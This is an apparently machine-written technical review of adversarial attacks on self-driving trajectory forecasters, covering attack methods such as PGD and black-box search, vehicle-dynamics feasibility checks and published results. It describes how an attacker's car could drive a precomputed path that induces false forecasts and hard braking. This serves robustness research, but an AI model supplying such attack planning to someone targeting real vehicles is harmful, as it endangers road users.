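# Realism and physical feasibility in adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction

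## Trajectory prediction and what it means to attack it

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from their recent motion. In a self-driving car, tracking software continuously joins the sensor detections of each nearby road user into a path. A learned model called a forecaster then uses that path and the surroundings to predict the road user's future positions, and the motion planner uses the forecast to choose the car's own speed and steering. An adversarial attack on trajectory prediction alters the recorded motion of one road user, usually slightly, to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Researchers use such attacks to find out how badly a forecaster can fail. Their results depend heavily on which alterations they allow, because many of the altered paths are ones that no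 real car or person could have produced.

### What a forecaster takes in and returns

The main input is a road user's history, which is its past positions observed at regular intervals up to the present. Most forecasting models also use a map and the histories of neighbouring road users. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes some newer models that work directly from camera or laser data. But the most widely used benchmarks supply tracked histories, and the attacks on trajectory prediction assume them.

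Much of the work on attacks uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes that the company nuTonomy (later Motional) recorded in Boston and Singapore. The cameras ran at 12 frames a second and the laser scanner at 20, but *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers kept two frames a second so that the sensors would line up. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes the forecasting task as predicting 12 future positions from 4 observed ones. The positions are half a second apart, so the observed ones span 1.5 seconds and the forecast reaches six seconds ahead. For a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s, the input is four points 5 m apart. A sensible forecast is twelve more points 5 m apart, which follow the lane if the map shows a curve.

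Other benchmarks use quite different time spans. In Argoverse 2, the forecaster receives five seconds of past positions, sampled ten times per second, and predicts the next six seconds at the same rate. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, it receives one second of history and predicts the next eight seconds.

Two figures summarise how wrong a forecast turned out to be. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between forecast and actual positions, averaged over the whole forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last position only. With p̂ for forecast positions, p for actual ones and T for the number of future positions:

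ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂(t) − p(t)‖, summed over t = 1 … T  
FDE = ‖p̂(T) − p(T)‖

Suppose a car drives straight on while its predicted position drifts a further 0.25 m to the left at each of the twelve steps. The error grows from 0.25 m at the first step to 3 m at the last. The mean of the twelve errors, the ADE, is 1.625 m. The last error, the FDE, is large enough to put most of the car in the next lane.

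Suppose instead that the forecast stays in the correct lane but lags behind the car by the same amounts. ADE and FDE would be identical, but a planner in the next lane would hardly react. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) therefore also measures the average deviation in a chosen direction (left, right, ahead or behind), and takes half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the point where an error probably changes what the victim does. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large ADE does not by itself entail a collision, and counts collisions in simulation.

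Errors of a few metres are also normal without an attack. On Argoverse 2, *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) reports an ADE of 3.11 m and an FDE of 8.25 m for a small neural network given only the history, and 4.40 m and 11.62 m for a constant-velocity prediction. An error under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the error on the unmodified history.

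Many forecasters return several possible futures, so the measured damage from an attack also depends on which ones are scored. Benchmarks commonly score the one closest to the true trajectory. Zhang and colleagues scored the most probable one, and Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) averaged over a hundred predictions. An attack could push the most probable future into the wrong lane but leave another near the true trajectory, and scoring only the closest one would then show almost no damage.

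### The attack

In the standard scenario, the attacker's car drives near a self-driving car (the victim) along a path the attacker has worked out in advance. The victim's sensors record this path accurately, but its forecaster predicts a manoeuvre that the attacker's car never makes, and its planner reacts to that prediction.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's car travels straight ahead alongside the victim car, never more than half a metre from where it would otherwise have been. Over three seconds, the forecast's average deviation to the left rises from 0.18 m to 1.27 m. The forecast path now crosses the victim car's path, as in a lane change, and the planning logic calls for braking at 12 m/s², which is more than most road cars can manage on dry asphalt. On a motorway, the danger would come from the traffic behind. In the reverse case, the attacker's car changes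 lanes while the forecast keeps it going straight, and the victim car gets the warning 2.5 seconds late. Both demonstrations used recorded traffic, and the team also reproduced a fake lane change against Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the history X, so the forecaster receives X + δ. How the attacker finds an effective δ depends on their access to the forecaster. An attacker with white-box access knows the forecaster's internal parameters and can calculate how each input affects the output, while one with black-box access can only submit histories and see the resulting predictions.

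The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats three steps:

1. Run the forecaster on the current altered history and compute the gradient, which gives, for every number the attacker may change, how fast the forecast error would grow if that number increased.
2. Move all those numbers a small step in the direction that makes the error grow.
3. If the result breaks one of the limits on the perturbation, replace it with the nearest one that respects them all.

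Cao and colleagues ran 30 rounds of this method, and Schumann and colleagues ran 100. The method will use whatever changes the limits allow, so how realistic the result is depends on which limits are set and which numbers are altered. Zhang and colleagues' method, which later papers call the search attack, shifts positions and then shrinks the shift until the trajectory meets limits drawn from the dataset. AdvDO alters acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) and uses a vehicle model to convert these into positions.

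Black-box attackers have to search by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues (2022) used particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the best-scoring ones, and it was about as effective as their white-box attack. The small search space helps explain this, since a nuScenes history has four positions, or eight coordinates, while an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes or no to each query, indicating whether the perturbation fooled the forecaster. It starts from a perturbation that already works and moves back towards the original history for as long as the answer stays yes. It made forecasters misidentify the intended manoeuvre in 41 to 81% of attempts.

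Hiding the model is thus a weak defence, and evaluators generally assume the attacker has white-box access. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

### Why a small change is not a harmless one

Research on adversarial attacks developed largely on images, where a simple rule limits how much the attacker can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the rule as a distance limit, under which the altered input must lie within some small ε of the original. For instance, no pixel may change by more than ε. The rule is based on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter the right answer, since a picture of a dog with slightly different pixels is still a picture of a dog. Each pixel can also change independently of its neighbours.

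Positions in a history do not have this freedom, because a vehicle has to get from each one to the next. The acceleration implied by three consecutive positions, Δt seconds apart, is roughly

a ≈ [p(t+1) − 2p(t) + p(t−1)] / Δt²

so moving the middle position by a distance d changes the implied acceleration by 2d/Δt². At ten positions a second, a shift of 5 cm adds 10 m/s². That is about the acceleration of gravity, and also about the most that a top sports car can do, by the figure Cao and colleagues give. At two positions a second the same 5 cm adds 0.4 m/s², which a passenger might not notice.

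The size of a perturbation doesn't show whether a car could have driven the altered path. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues used PGD to attack histories recorded at ten positions a second, capping the displacement at 0.9 m but setting no limit on acceleration. The altered positions lay less than 0.2 m from the originals on average, but the mean acceleration along the path rose from 0.5 to 53 m/s², more than five times gravity, and the mean curvature corresponded to a turning radius of about 5 cm. When they perturbed acceleration and curvature instead, the positions moved further, by half a metre on average in one configuration, while the mean acceleration stayed below 2 m/s².

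Li and colleagues, by contrast, set no explicit physical limits. They argue that hand-set limits describe real vehicles poorly and trap the optimiser, and that staying close to the original path is enough to keep the motion realistic. Their perturbations stay under 0.45 m. The argument has some merit on the datasets they used, which record two positions a second. Moving one position by 0.45 m there adds an acceleration of 3.6 m/s², equivalent to firm braking, but at ten positions a second it would add 90 m/s². Staying close to the original path can therefore replace physical limits only when the samples are far apart, and such data don't show what the car did between samples.

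The image rule also fails because it depends on knowing the right answer after the input is altered, as we do when an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. For an altered history, the right answer is the future that would have followed it, which nobody recorded. Evaluators have mostly scored the forecast against the future that followed the original history. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, point out that a car with the altered past might be unable to reach that future. Part of the measured error would then come from the scoring method rather than the forecaster.

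### Four meanings of "realistic"

Papers on these attacks describe their trajectories as realistic, natural or feasible, and the words cover at least four separate requirements.

A trajectory is *dynamically feasible* if a real vehicle could follow it within its limits of acceleration, steering and tyre grip. Dynamic feasibility does not depend on other road users.

A trajectory is *plausible* if it looks like ordinary behaviour to a human observer or passes an anomaly detector, which is software that flags unusual motion. A car that alternates between braking and accelerating every half second may stay within physical limits and still look abnormal. Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration changed often in their altered histories, which is rare in ordinary driving.

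A trajectory is *consistent* if the altered past leads naturally into what the vehicle does next. Schumann and colleagues give the example of an attacker who means to turn left across the victim car's path while appearing to go straight on. If the perturbation leaves the attacker's car too fast or too far over to make the turn, it will go straight on. The forecast is then correct and the attack has not fooled the victim car, but the ADE is large because it is measured against the original left turn.

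Finally, it is *executable* if an attacker could drive it on a road, where steering and brakes never respond exactly as commanded and the attacker can only estimate the victim car's motion. The 2022 scenario assumes that the attacker follows the computed path exactly, perhaps under software control, which is a strong assumption when the whole perturbation may be 20 cm wide. This requirement also covers what the attacker must know about the forecaster and the surrounding traffic.

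Every executable trajectory is dynamically feasible, but otherwise the requirements mostly don't imply one another. For example, a violent swerve can be feasible but very implausible. A gentle drift can pass every check on the history alone and still make impossible the future that the evaluator scores it against.

### Two reasons to run the test

A test's purpose determines how many of these requirements it must meet. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defending against an adversary who will actually attack from measuring a system's worst-case behavior, and they insist that the method should depend on the purpose.

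Security analysis is meant to determine whether someone could carry out the attack on a self-driving car on the road. The attack must meet all four requirements, though plausibility matters only to the extent that a detector or person would notice the odd motion and respond in time. There must also be an attacker with a motive, and Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

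Worst-case evaluation is useful even without a real attacker, because the optimiser can find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Ordinary accuracy scores can also miss such weaknesses. In the 2026 experiments of Schumann and colleagues on traffic from German roundabouts, the forecaster Trajectron++ was much more accurate than ADAPT on unmodified histories, with an ADE of 0.12 m against 0.54 m. Under a feasible attack with a displacement limit of 0.25 m, the error of Trajectron++ rose to 4.99 m, while that of ADAPT rose only to 0.66 m.

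For this purpose, the trajectory must be dynamically feasible and consistent, because otherwise the failure it exposes could never occur in traffic. It need not be executable, since nobody has to produce the motion on demand. Plausibility becomes a matter of degree. A forecaster has to cope with the implausible things that drunk and distracted drivers do, but a failure that only very strange motion can trigger deserves less weight than one triggered by motion close to everyday driving.

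Physical feasibility matters less when the aim is to prove that a forecaster is safe than when the aim is to show that it fails. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes a certified radius for pedestrian forecasters, a size of perturbation within which the forecast provably stays within bounds. Perturbations within that radius may include motions that no pedestrian could perform. The guarantee still holds for the possible motions, though including the impossible ones may make the forecaster look more fragile than it is. An attack that relies on an impossible motion, however, does not show that the forecaster would fail on the road.

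## Computing acceleration and curvature from positions, and the limits of a real car

A trajectory history contains only positions, while the limits of a real car concern acceleration, steering and grip. An evaluator has to compute these from the positions before checking them, and the results depend heavily on the dataset's sampling rate.

### The formulas

Let p(t) = (x(t), y(t)) be the position at sample t, and Δt the time between samples. Subtracting neighbouring values gives:

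speed: v(t) = ‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖ / Δt  
heading: θ(t) = atan2(y(t) − y(t−1), x(t) − x(t−1))  
acceleration: a(t) = [v(t+1) − v(t)] / Δt  
jerk: j(t) = ‖p(t+2) − 3p(t+1) + 3p(t) − p(t−1)‖ / Δt³  
curvature: κ(t) = [θ(t+1) − θ(t)] / [v(t)·Δt]

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Heading is the direction of travel, which the atan2 function computes from a displacement. Curvature is the change of heading per metre travelled, so a car that turns by 0.1 radians over 5 m has a curvature of 0.02 per metre and is on a circle of 50 m radius. Before computing curvature, the heading difference must be wrapped into the range −π to π, or a car whose heading passes through due west will appear to spin.

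Each round of differencing leaves one fewer value. The four positions in a nuScenes history therefore yield three speeds, two accelerations and one value of jerk, which is little data for judging a trajectory.

The formula for a(t) covers only speeding up and slowing down. Even at constant speed, a car on a bend accelerates towards the inside by v²κ. An evaluator needs both components, which *Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (Ziehn, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) derives from the first and second derivatives of the trajectory.

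### One shifted point at two sampling rates

As noted earlier, moving one position by d changes the computed acceleration there by 2d/Δt². Each neighbour changes by half as much in the opposite direction. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s and an attacker moves one of its recorded positions forward by 0.2 m. The step before that position becomes longer and the step after it shorter, so the computed speed first rises and then falls:

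| | 2 samples per second | 10 samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Computed speeds (m/s) | 10, 10.4, 9.6, 10 | 10, 12, 8, 10 |
| Computed accelerations (m/s²) | +0.8, −1.6, +0.8 | +20, −40, +20 |

The values in the left-hand column could come from a driver briefly touching the brake, but those in the right-hand column include braking at four times gravity. Jerk changes even more, by up to 3d/Δt³, which is 4.8 m/s³ at two samples per second and 600 m/s³ at ten. Moving only the last position of the history changes the acceleration by d/Δt² instead of 2d/Δt², because only one step changes. Moving every position by the same 20 cm doesn't change the acceleration.

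If the attacker moves the point sideways instead, the speeds hardly change. At ten samples per second they become 10, 10.2, 10.2 and 10 m/s, so a check on a(t) alone would show at most 2 m/s², even though the sideways acceleration v²κ is still about 40 m/s².

Measurement errors in the positions also affect the computed acceleration. Ziehn and colleagues tracked their test car by satellite positioning with centimetre accuracy at about ten samples per second, and even then a 1 cm error in one position changes the computed acceleration by 2 m/s². *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) argues that speed, acceleration and turning rate cannot be estimated accurately from a forecaster's discrete output positions, so it joins the positions with smooth cubic curves and judges feasibility by curvature alone. Schumann and colleagues smoothed their noisy recordings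 with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a polynomial to each short stretch of data. Smoothing has to come before the attack, since a filter applied afterwards would also remove part of the perturbation. It also helps to run every check on the unmodified histories, because if many of those fail, the check is mostly measuring tracking error.

### The bicycle model, forwards and backwards

A vehicle model ties these quantities together, so that positions follow from what the driver does. The usual choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. It treats the road as flat and assumes that the tyres never slip, so the car cannot move sideways. Schumann and colleagues use a version that needs only positions. In the forward direction, the acceleration and curvature at one sample determine the next state:

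v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)·Δt  
θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)·κ(t)·Δt  
x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)·cos θ(t+1)·Δt  
y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1)·sin θ(t+1)·Δt

The inverse recovers the control inputs from the positions. The displacement from t to t+1 gives v(t+1) and θ(t+1), and the formulas above then give a(t) and κ(t). Because no position precedes the first, Schumann and colleagues assume that speed and heading there equal those of the first step. This makes the first acceleration and curvature zero, so only two of the three pairs of inputs in a nuScenes history carry any information.

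Other versions differ in detail. The bicycle model in the driving simulator *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) starts from recorded velocities and moves the car by vΔt + ½aΔt² at each step. Either version works, but the inverse has to match the forward model. Otherwise, feeding the extracted inputs back in produces a different path, and the evaluator will count the difference as part of the perturbation. Extracting the inputs and feeding them back in once, with no perturbation, is enough to catch a mismatch.

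### Slow and reversing cars

Computing curvature involves dividing by the distance travelled, so the result becomes unstable as a car comes to a stop. If a car creeps forward by 2 cm per sample and a tracking error puts one position 1 cm to the side, the computed heading swings by 53° at that position. Over about 2 cm, that is a curvature of more than 40 per metre, or a turning radius under 2.5 cm, even though the car has done nothing unusual. Some of the extreme curvature that Schumann and colleagues found under position attacks may come from this effect, since drivers in their data sometimes waited at the junction before turning. The effect doesn't explain the extreme accelerations in the same attacks, because computing acceleration doesn't involve dividing by speed.

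*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets the curvature to zero whenever the speed at either end of a step is below 0.6 m/s. This removes the false alarms, but an optimiser could then slide a parked car sideways at 0.5 m/s for a whole second without breaking the curvature limit. For slow vehicles, capping the sideways displacement directly, in metres, seems safer.

Reversing causes a different error, because the car's direction of travel flips by 180° although the car has not turned. Ziehn and colleagues point out that the path then has a sharp point even though both coordinates change smoothly, and they add a variable for reverse gear. A tracked history has no such variable, so Schumann and colleagues infer it. If the displacement points more than 90° away from the current heading, they keep the heading and change the sign of the speed. Without this rule, a car sampled ten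 times per second that rolls forward at 0.3 m/s and then back at the same speed would appear to turn through half a circle in 3 cm. With the rule, it gets an acceleration of −6 m/s², which is hard braking but possible.

### What happens between samples

Dense sampling magnifies small errors, while sparse sampling hides large accelerations. On a straight road, the acceleration computed from three positions is a weighted average of the car's real acceleration over the two time steps between them, so the real peak is at least as high as the computed value and usually higher.

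Suppose a car's average speeds over three successive half-second steps are 10, 11 and 10 m/s. The formula gives accelerations of +2 and −2 m/s², which would pass a limit of 2 m/s². But a real car would need at least 2.67 m/s² to produce those averages, speeding up at that rate until the middle of the second step and then slowing down at the same rate. If the speeds kept alternating between 10 and 11 m/s, the car would need 4 m/s², twice the computed value. So if the positions are exact, a computed acceleration above the limit proves that no car drove that history, but a history can pass the check and still be impossible to drive.

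Cao and colleagues respond to this in AdvDO by reconstructing a dense trajectory between the recorded positions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Join the recorded positions with straight lines and place extra positions at regular intervals along them.
2. Run the inverse bicycle model on this dense path to get an acceleration and a curvature for every short step.
3. Adjust those control inputs by gradient descent, running the forward model each time, so as to minimise

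MSE(D, X) + l_dyn(θ, v, a, κ)

The first term is the mean squared distance between the dense trajectory D and the recorded history X. The second is a penalty that grows as heading, speed, acceleration or curvature leaves its allowed range. The straight lines of step 1 have impossible corners at the recorded positions, and the optimisation rounds them off. The optimisation changes inputs rather than positions, so every candidate is a path the bicycle model can produce. AdvDO then starts its attack from the reconstructed inputs.

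Many dense trajectories pass through the same sparse positions, so the reconstruction cannot recover what the recorded car did between samples. But an evaluator judging an altered history needs only one drivable path through its positions. The evaluator still has to check that the optimisation found one, because both terms are penalties and the result may miss a position slightly or exceed a limit. Cao and colleagues ran only five optimisation steps. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the optimiser may have missed a drivable path.

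### Steering, braking and acceleration limits

The steering geometry caps the curvature. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) gives the limit as

κ_max = tan(δ_max) / L

where δ_max is the largest angle of the front wheels and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. It compares this with the curvature of the circle through each three consecutive positions, an alternative to the heading formula that needs no timing. A wheelbase of 2.7 m and an angle of 35° give 0.26 per metre, a turning radius of 3.9 m.

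That radius refers to the middle of the rear axle, whereas a car's published turning circle is the diameter of the circle that its outer front wheel follows. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) converts one into the other for a BMW 7 Series with a wheelbase of 3.21 m, a turning circle of 12.9 m and 1.61 m between left and right wheels:

R = √((12.9/2)² − 3.21²) − 1.61/2 = 4.79 m

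The maximum curvature of this large car is thus 0.21 per metre. An evaluator who halved the turning circle to get the radius would set the limit at 0.155 per metre and reject turns that the car can make. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* gives the minimum turning radius of a regular sedan as 4.5 to 6 m, but uses a deliberately lenient threshold and calls a path infeasible only below 3 m. In its 2021 tests, at least 16.5% of the trajectories from the learned forecasters without physical constraints still broke this limit, with no attack involved.

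The front wheels also take time to turn. Polack, Altché and colleagues (*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, 2018) cap the steering rate of their simulated car at 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and the wheels nearly straight, curvature can then change by about 0.19 per metre each second, or 0.019 between samples taken ten times a second. Limiting the curvature at each sample does not limit how fast it changes between samples. Schumann and colleagues let the perturbation change curvature by up to 0.05 per metre in either direction at every sample, so their limits permit a jump of 0.1 between neighbouring samples, about five times what this steering rate allows.

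Published figures for acceleration and braking range from values seen in everyday driving to the most that tyre grip allows. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* fits its values for gentle driving to recorded expert trajectories and uses fixed values for strong braking. Both sets have one value below 60 km/h and a higher one above. Fu and colleagues fitted their model to the self-driving car's logged motion, using roughly the highest values they saw, rounded up. *AMYTISS* (2020) lists a friction coefficient of 1.05 for a BMW 320i, which corresponds to about 10.3 m/s².

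| Situation | Acceleration (m/s²) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle speeding up | 1.0 to 1.5 | *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* |
| Gentle braking | 1.3 to 1.7 | same |
| Strong braking | 3.0 to 5.5 | same |
| Highest in logged driving, rounded up | 6 | Fu and colleagues |
| Braking limit of a simulated car | 8 | Polack and colleagues |
| Sideways, VW e-Golf on a test track | above 7.5 | Ziehn and colleagues |
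| Tyre grip, any direction | about 10.3 | *AMYTISS* |

*AdvSim* (2021), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, uses limits near the top of this table, with ±2 m/s² along the path, ±3 m/s² sideways and ±0.2 per metre of curvature. Cao and colleagues adopted the same values. These limits describe calm driving, and a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child in the road would exceed them. The lower rows are therefore better for testing dynamic feasibility, while the upper rows are relevant to plausibility.

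### Grip as a joint limit

Tyres can push a car only so hard in total, whether along the road or across it. *VLM-CASE* (2026) writes this as the friction circle:

√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μg

Here μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². With μ = 1, roughly the value for a dry road, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has 5.7 m/s² left for cornering. Separate limits of 8 m/s² for braking and 9.81 m/s² for cornering would allow both at once, a combined acceleration of 12.7 m/s², which is more than the tyres can supply.

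Speed makes a much bigger difference, since the sideways term grows with its square:

| Speed | Highest curvature with μ = 1 (per metre) | Sideways acceleration at 0.05 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.26, set by the steering | 1.3 m/s² |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.098 | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 0.044 | 11.3 m/s² |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.025 | 20 m/s² |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.011 | 45 m/s² |

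Below about 22 km/h, a car with the 2.7 m wheelbase reaches its steering limit before its tyres run out of grip. Above that speed, grip is the tighter limit, and a fixed limit on curvature soon does little to keep trajectories feasible. On a straight road at 15 m/s, a perturbation that changes the curvature by 0.05 per metre, the most that Schumann and colleagues allow, requires about 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than the tyres can provide. Their vehicles were turning left at a junction, where speeds are low, so this probably mattered little there, but it would matter a great deal on a motorway.

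The limits from *Waymax*, which *ReactSim-Bench* still used in 2026, reject some realistic braking and allow impossible turns. They rule out emergency braking above 6 m/s², but they limit curvature separately from speed, so a car at 15 m/s can have a curvature of 0.3 per metre. That is a sideways acceleration of about 67 m/s², nearly seven times gravity. Cao and colleagues' penalty also treats heading, speed, acceleration and curvature separately. *AdvSim* does limit sideways acceleration, and an evaluator who copies its limits should include that one.

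The circle is an approximation. *High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* (2017) instead randomly samples a detailed vehicle model to find which combinations of acceleration it can reach, then encloses them in a set of simple constraints. When the car and road surface behind a history are unknown, that precision adds little, and the choice of μ matters more. Some engineers also keep a margin below the limit. For example, *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) holds sideways acceleration to 0.85μg.

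The bicycle model becomes unreliable well before the tyres reach their limit. Polack and colleagues compared it with a more detailed simulation on bends of constant radius and concluded that it holds only while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, about 5 m/s² on a dry road. On Ziehn and colleagues' test track, the model underestimated the steering angle by more than 5% in two stretches of hard cornering, because the front tyres were slipping and the driver had to steer further than the geometry alone would require. The curvature of the driven path is unaffected because it is computed from the positions alone. A history with sideways acceleration between 0.5μg and μg can therefore still be feasible, but the model's steering angle for it is too small.

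## Limiting how far each position moves

The simplest way to keep an altered history realistic is to cap the distance between each altered position and the original one. Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 1 m. Lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 m of free space on each side. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, did the same calculation with a 3.5 m lane and got 0.9 m.

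The calculation assumes a car of ordinary width in the middle of its lane. A car driving 0.4 m left of centre has only 0.6 m free on that side, and a lorry 2.5 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has only 0.6 m on each side. An evaluator with a map can calculate the free space for each history instead of using one figure.

Lane width is also no reason to limit movement along the road. A car at 10 m/s that is 1 m ahead of its original position is only a tenth of a second early. Schumann and colleagues tested a looser measure, the distance to the nearest point on the original path, which lets the car run early or late. They kept the ordinary cap for the last position of the history so the car could still complete its turn. Because they alter control inputs instead of positions, they cannot directly shorten a shift that is too long. Instead, they add a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the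 distance in metres. The penalty is about 0.1 at zero, 0.9 at 0.5 m and 4.6 at 0.89 m, and it grows without limit as d approaches 0.9 m.

Capping how far each position moves does little to limit acceleration. If an attack shifts three successive positions forwards, backwards and forwards by a distance d, the acceleration computed at the middle one changes by 4d/Δt², where Δt is the time between samples. For a 1 m shift, that is 16 m/s² at two samples per second and 400 m/s² at ten, both beyond what any road car can do.

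### The search attack

Zhang and colleagues therefore added limits on motion based on recorded traffic. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of five quantities over all trajectories in the test data: speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate of change (jerk) of each acceleration. An altered history had to stay within μ ± 3σ on all five. If the values followed a normal distribution, that range would contain 99.7% of them (the paper gives 99.9%). The check also includes three real positions before and after the altered stretch, so that it joins smoothly onto the rest.

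The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ of the positions in the history X.
2. Find the largest factor θ between 0 and 1 for which X + θδ respects every limit, and replace δ with θδ.
3. Run the forecaster on the altered history and measure the error.
4. Change δ by a small step in the direction that increases the error, and return to step 2.

After 100 rounds, the attack returns the perturbation that caused the largest error. Ordinary PGD replaces a forbidden perturbation with the nearest permitted one. The search attack instead shrinks the forbidden perturbation, which preserves its shape.

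Suppose a car in nuScenes drives straight at a steady 10 m/s, and the optimiser proposes moving its four positions forward by 10, 30, 50 and 10 cm. The real positions on either side stay where they are. Differencing the altered positions, half a second apart, gives these values:

| Quantity | Largest value with the full perturbation | Limit | Largest permitted θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1 |
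| Speed | 10.4 m/s | 17.198 m/s | 1 |
| Acceleration along the road | 2.4 m/s² | 2.550 m/s² | 1 |
| Jerk along the road | 7.2 m/s³ | 3.914 m/s³ | 0.54 |

Only the jerk is too high. Between the third and fourth positions, the acceleration changes from −2.4 to +1.2 m/s² within half a second, which is a jerk of 7.2 m/s³. The limit is 3.914 m/s³, so the shifts are multiplied by 3.914 / 7.2 = 0.54, which reduces them to about 5, 16, 27 and 5 cm.

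This division works because the original car had no acceleration or jerk. If it had already been braking at 2 m/s², a perturbation could have added only 0.55 m/s² of braking before reaching the limit, so one that added 2.4 m/s² would have had to be scaled down to 23% of its size.

The limits that Zhang and colleagues obtained differ greatly between their three datasets. Apolloscape contains city traffic recorded by Baidu, and NGSIM contains traffic on American motorways. The last two rows below apply the formulas for a single shifted position to a car that drives straight at a steady speed:

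| | Apolloscape | nuScenes | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per second | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Speed limit (m/s) | 21.1 | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| Acceleration along / across (m/s²) | 9.91 / 1.91 | 2.55 / 0.94 | 1.46 / 0.62 |
| Jerk along / across (m/s³) | 16.8 / 3.15 | 3.91 / 1.07 | 1.96 / 0.93 |
| Largest single shift along the road | 70 cm | 16 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Largest single shift across the road | 13 cm | 4.5 cm | 0.25 cm |

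In every column, the jerk limit keeps the shift of a single position well below the 1 m cap. Larger shifts are possible only if several neighbouring positions move together.

### Results from 2022

Zhang and colleagues attacked three forecasters, GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++, in 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each dataset. These results concern attacks on a single forecast. The table gives the ADE in metres before and after the white-box attack:

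| Forecaster | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | no map | no map | 2.69 → 6.81 |

On average, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. The increase ranged from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane width.

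Percentage increases in error can also mislead, because they depend on how accurate the forecaster was before the attack. On Apolloscape, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ had almost the same error under attack, about 7.1 m, but the percentage increase was larger for Trajectron++ because its original error was lower. On nuScenes, Trajectron++'s error rose by 153% with the map and 64% without it, although its error under attack was almost 2 m smaller with the map.

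Removing the other road users from the scene made no clear difference to the error under attack, so the attacker's own history mattered most. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, and changes to the earlier ones had little effect. It had the lowest error under attack of the three forecasters on Apolloscape and NGSIM. When Zhang and colleagues applied a perturbation made for one forecaster to another, the error rose in about 90% of cases. All three forecasters date from 2019 or 2020, so these figures don't measure how current ones perform.

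Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attack on Apolloscape with the cap tightened from 1 m to 0.2 m. The increase in ADE dropped from 239% to 86%, and the increase in FDE from 206% to 80%. The average deviation along the road fell from 6.31 m to 1.40 m, while the deviation across it fell only from 2.49 m to 1.31 m. The Apolloscape limits probably explain the difference, because they already restricted sideways shifts but were so loose along the road that the 1 m cap was one of the few real restrictions there.

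The 86% increase is the better evidence of the two. At two samples per second, shifts of up to 20 cm can add at most 3.2 m/s² to the computed acceleration, whatever the dataset's statistics. With a cap of 1 m, the result depends on the acceleration limit of 9.91 m/s², which is close to the maximum that tyres can produce on a dry road.

### What recorded data do to the limits

Limits of this kind reflect the dataset, including its errors. The limit on acceleration along the road is almost seven times higher for Apolloscape than for NGSIM, although the cars are much the same. The NGSIM limit of 1.46 m/s² is within the range of gentle braking, so an attacker's car cannot brake firmly under it.

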